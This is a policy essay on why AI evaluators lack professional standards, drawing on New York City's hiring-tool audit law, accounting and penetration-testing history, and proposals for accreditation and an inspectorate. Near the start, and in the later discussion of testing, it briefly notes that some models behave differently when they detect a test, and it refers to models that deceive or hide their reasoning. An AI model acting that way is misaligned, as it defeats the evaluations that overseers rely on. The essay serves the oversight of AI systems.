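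## Why accepted standards are missing, and whether to hurry them

In 2022, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published the first broad survey of people who audit algorithms. They listed 438 individuals and 189 organisations in or near the field, got answers from 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. The researchers wanted laws to require independent audits against clearly defined standards. They were more tentative about the auditors, recommending formal evaluation and only "potentially" accreditation. The survey came out some months before ChatGPT, when the systems auditors examined were much simpler. Auditors already lacked accepted standards then, so the peculiarities of frontier models can't fully explain why standards are missing.

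### Immature science and fast-changing models

Perhaps evaluators have no standards because nobody yet knows how to measure AI risks well. The measurements are certainly poor. Automatic graders give different ratings to the same replies, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The UK government's plan for the assurance market cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

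Immature science explains well why there is no technical test standard, but not why evaluators have no enforceable rules of conduct. A profession can forbid its members to invent results or hide who paid them even if it can't yet measure deception in a model. Penetration testers, for example, have professional bodies with codes of conduct, although they still have no agreed measure of how secure a network is.

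Standards may also be missing because AI changes so quickly. Brundage and colleagues point out that traditional standards take years to update, while AI's capabilities can change within months. A test written for a chatbot may be useless for an agent with its own computer. But rules about the people doing the testing stay useful longer than rules about the tests. A ban on examiners owning shares in the company they examine will make as much sense in 2030 as it does now. Computer security also changes quickly, and its better exams deal with this by asking candidates to break into machines they haven't seen before.

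### New York tries a mandate

A simpler explanation is that no law required anyone to buy an evaluation, so nobody had to define what a good one was. If that is the main cause, standards should appear soon after evaluations become mandatory.

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test. Since July 2023, it has barred employers in the city from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page.

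The city's law requires employers to publish an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. Since the calculation is easy and hiring tools are far simpler than frontier models, neither immature science nor speed can explain much of what followed.

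In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched for the audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it needed one, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

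The results employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, of the tools on sale would fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These clients risked a city fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a bad ratio could have provided evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case.

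The companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024) by Groves and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 people who worked under the law. They disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing problems and some certified that another auditor had done the job properly. One interviewee refused the title because they believed auditors shouldn't give advice, while others saw no conflict between auditing and advising. Some employers had used one of their own departments and called it independent.

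The auditors also had a lot of freedom over data. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules left auditors, or a future standards body, to decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor interviewed said it would be very easy to choose rows of a client's data that gave excellent results, though they would not do it. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

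*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected all 116 audits its authors could find up to November 2024. It found that missing data about applicants could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 150 of 300 men and 135 of 300 women, so that the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If half of them are women, and the tool selects 100 of the 200 men but only 40 of the 200 women, the true ratio is 0.7, below the four-fifths threshold. An auditing standard could require auditors to show how much the missing data might change the ratio.

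The city did not check this work reliably. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed the audit among three developments that show employers where regulation is heading.

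Weak enforcement and employers' freedom to decide whether the law applied to them explain the small number of audits better than the lack of professional standards does. But standards could have settled whether an in-house department counts as independent, which data an auditor must use and what to do about gaps. The mandate created demand for audits but gave employers little reason to want a thorough one, since a superficial audit satisfied the law just as well. More than two years later, the auditors still had no accepted standards.

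Illinois is less likely to have trouble with null compliance when its audits of frontier developers begin in 2028, because there are so few large developers that outsiders will know whose audits to expect. But outsiders will find it much harder than New York's Comptroller did to tell whether an auditor has chosen flattering evidence, because they can't check the result by dividing a few numbers.

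### Contracts, disciplines and liability

Access contracts may also have kept standards from forming. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke and their terms as rarely public. In New York, confidentiality agreements between employers and software vendors kept some auditors from the data they needed. Contracts therefore help explain why evaluators can't always follow published terms such as AEF-1. They don't explain the lack of an entry exam, because an exam would not need any developer's permission as long as candidates could practise on open models.

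Differences between disciplines have slowed agreement. The New York auditors reported backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. One organisation followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance work other than auditing accounts. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, argues that this standard can apply to AI but accepts that people may debate whether it is enough.

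Frontier evaluators come from even more traditions, and some of their habits conflict. A scientist expects to publish enough detail for others to repeat her work. A security tester keeps a flaw quiet until the company has had time to fix it, and an accountant keeps a client's papers confidential. A shared code would be difficult, though not impossible, to write, because its drafters would have to decide which habit prevails when, for example, a biologist finds that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen.

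Careless evaluators also face little legal risk. In New York, employers pay the fines, and few AI evaluators anywhere have been sued over a lenient report. The lack of liability and the lack of standards reinforce each other. To decide whether someone was careless, a court usually asks what a competent member of their profession would have done, and it would find few accepted standards for frontier evaluators. Since hardly any cases exist, there is no direct evidence of how much a greater threat of lawsuits would improve evaluators' work, though the history of accounting suggests it would help.

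### What changed for accountants and security testers

Older occupations had many of the same problems before they agreed on standards.

| Possible cause | American financial auditing before 1933 | Penetration testing around 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Immature measurement | Yes, companies had wide choice of accounting methods | Yes, and still true |
| Fast change in what they examine | Not to the same degree | Yes |
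| No general legal requirement | Yes | Yes |
| Clients set the terms | Yes | Yes, and they still do |
| Several disciplines | No | Yes |
| Little liability for carelessness | Yes, towards most investors and lenders | Mostly |

American accountants had an entry exam well before they had a federal mandate. New York passed its law on certified public accountants in 1896. In 1931, the state's highest court held in *Ultramares v. Touche* that a lender who had relied on a careless audit generally couldn't sue the auditor for negligence. The Securities Act of 1933 changed this for new share issues. It required independent accountants to certify the issuer's accounts, and let investors sue over false figures unless the accountant could show a proper investigation. In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules.

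Standards for the audit itself took longer, even with a mandate, a regulator and liability in place. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its assets, largely stock in warehouses and money that customers supposedly owed. Its auditors had not visited the warehouses, because that wasn't customary. In 1939 the accountants' professional institute told its members to observe stocktaking and confirm debts with customers. It adopted a general set of auditing standards in 1948, 15 years after the first securities law.

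When Enron collapsed in 2001, auditing standards had existed for half a century. Auditors wrote the standards themselves, and firms reviewed one another's work. In 2002 Congress gave both jobs, for audits of public companies, to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) under the SEC's supervision. In 2003 the board adopted the profession's existing standards as interim ones and began inspecting the firms, without waiting until it had written better rules. The improvement in that case came from an outsider checking whether auditors did what they had promised.

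Security testers got their standards more through private demand. From 2004, the payment card companies required businesses that handled card data to commission regular penetration tests. Testing firms founded CREST in 2006. The field accumulated so many certificates that employers had trouble comparing them. In 2021 the British government launched the UK Cyber Security Council, partly because the field lacked a universal professional standard. The council's common standard of competence is the part of its work most relevant to AI evaluators, although the council didn't make security easier to measure or slow attackers down.

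Both occupations set standards before measurement had matured or their subject had stopped changing quickly, once somebody with power over the client began to demand the service and could refuse inadequate work. The SEC could reject a company's accounts, and a card company could fine a business or stop it from taking cards. Frontier evaluators work mainly for developers who can accept whatever report they like, and this seems to be the most important reason general standards are missing. Immature science mainly explains why technical standards would be hard to write.

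### The case for hurrying

The argument for developing standards quickly is that mandates are coming whether or not the profession is ready. That is true in Illinois, and California has to publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027. If standards take as long to develop as they did in accounting, work that begins when the first mandate takes effect will finish far too late.

Advocates of setting standards quickly also assume that unqualified people will take the auditing work. New York's rules for hiring tools support that assumption, since anyone without a financial stake could become an auditor. High fees from frontier developers would attract many more applicants than hiring-tool audits did. Some developers would still choose good evaluators, but one that mainly wanted to reassure outsiders would have little reason to reject a weak applicant.

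The next claim is that clients, officials and the public would not notice the difference. New York's reviewers missed most of the potential problems that the Comptroller found, even though those audits consisted mostly of simple ratios. There is little reason to expect a state official to do better when reviewing an assessment of whether a model hides its reasoning.

It is harder to show that a bad audit does more harm than no audit. Few New York job seekers can have relied on documents that trained students struggled to find. But people can be falsely reassured without reading the audits. Gerchick and colleagues quote 2023 news coverage telling readers that companies now had to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The law did not require this. A government that believed something similar about a frontier model might let hospitals or the army depend on it. Nobody has measured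 this risk, but it is serious enough to justify some rules before the mandates begin.

### The case for waiting

Critics of setting standards quickly worry that doing so will preserve weak methods. The four-fifths rule, which dates from federal guidelines of 1978, is an example. Groves and colleagues describe it as a bureaucratic compromise without an empirical basis, yet employers and auditors still organise their work around it 45 years later, including under a city law that doesn't require anyone to meet it. If officials fixed a pass mark for today's tests of deception, developers would train their models to reach it, and the mark could stay in use after it no longer had any connection with honesty. This is a strong argument against compulsory tests and pass marks, but a much weaker one against requiring evaluators to disclose how they tested.

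Standards can also favour large firms. According to the UK government, certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, typically took six months to a year and cost so much that many companies opted out. A group of six researchers can't spread such costs over hundreds of clients as a consultancy can. California already gives accountants an easier route through their own profession's rules. A regulator could reduce the problem by charging small evaluators less and by examining what they can do instead of how many policies they have written.

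A related fear is that professionals will push out everyone else. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini wanted people whom an AI system might harm to take part directly in audits, and few of those people would hold a certificate. In New York, university researchers, their students and a civil liberties group exposed the weaknesses of the city's regime well before the Comptroller did, and they didn't need a licence to do it. But a state could require credentials only from the person who signs a compulsory audit and leave everyone else free to investigate and criticise. Brundage and colleagues would also let people without accreditation do limited jobs in official audits, such as technical analysis.

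The British government warns that customers may take a certificate as a sign that experts agree when they don't. This is a real risk for methods of finding a model's hidden abilities, which experts disagree about. But experts agree that evaluators should report how long they tested and keep their records. The government's argument is therefore a reason to delay standards for finding hidden abilities, but not standards for reporting and record-keeping.

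Evaluators could agree on rules for conflicts of interest, records and disclosure now, because most of the objections to haste concern technical methods. Those methods need more time. In the meantime, evaluators could choose their own, as long as they explained the choice and let someone else repeat a sample of the work. Without that check, rules of conduct would leave much of the problem unsolved, because honest people can still do poor evaluations. Competence standards could come sooner than standard methods but are less ready than rules of conduct. An early practical exam would probably test some of the wrong skills, but it could still exclude people who had never evaluated a model.

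### Who would check the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to audit the auditors. It would inspect auditors' work and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could pay more than a government does to compete for experts. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether the second auditor reached the same conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint the board, so that no single one controls it, and that many of its members come from outside both AI and auditing.

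The original PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed. The board tends to choose riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but the finding still shows why a standard without inspection deserves little trust. A similar body for frontier AI could inspect developers, but the field has so few experts that its inspectors would often be former colleagues of the people they inspected. It would also need political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, although the Senate dropped that part.

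Accreditation could start sooner because it doesn't need a new law. Under the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, all auditors would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then earn endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or alignment. A firm's accreditation would depend on its staff and its quality controls. Academic researchers could add to the supply of evaluators by taking extra training and working on audits part-time.

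However, the only people qualified to write and mark the exams already work for evaluators or developers, and they could design exams that favor candidates with backgrounds like their own. An accreditation scheme would need outsiders on its board for the same reason as the inspectorate, and it should publish how often two examiners give the same candidate the same mark.

Provisional standards would deal more directly with the fear that weak methods will become fixed. The International Organization for Standardization publishes "publicly available specifications", which it must withdraw or convert into a more permanent document after six years at most. Frontier AI would need shorter periods, perhaps 18 months. A standard for testing whether models can hack networks might then lapse unless its drafters showed that separate teams had used it and got similar results.

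A standard with an expiry date has to actually expire on that date. When the PCAOB adopted its interim standards in 2003, it expected to replace them, but some were still in force 20 years later. But if a standard expires without a successor, evaluators are left without guidance just when a developer might prefer a weaker test. One solution is to keep the duty to disclose and justify a method in force after the standard for that method expires.

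Licensed private regulators would change the system most. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for them in 2019, before Clark co-founded Anthropic. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as an acceptable accident rate, and license private organisations that developed their own rules and tests for achieving them. Each AI company would have to hire one licensed regulator, and the government would revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients did badly on those outcomes. Competition should produce better rules and tests than a state agency could write, and the regulators could revise them quickly.

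The scheme works only if the government can measure the outcomes. It could count crashes by self-driving cars, but AI catastrophes might be so rare that it would take decades to tell a strict regulator from a lenient one. Until then, companies would have a strong incentive to choose the lenient one. Assigning regulators at random would remove that choice, but also some of the competition that was supposed to improve their methods. For catastrophic risks, licensed regulators therefore depend on the sort of inspection that a PCAOB for AI would provide, and it would be unwise to create them before that inspection exists.

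Legislators will probably take years to set up an inspectorate, but California's agency can use its criteria to make a start, even if experts don't agree on the best way to test a frontier model. It could require verification organisations to disclose their methods, keep their files in a form another team can follow and let outsiders repeat a sample of their tests. It could also put an expiry date on every technical requirement.
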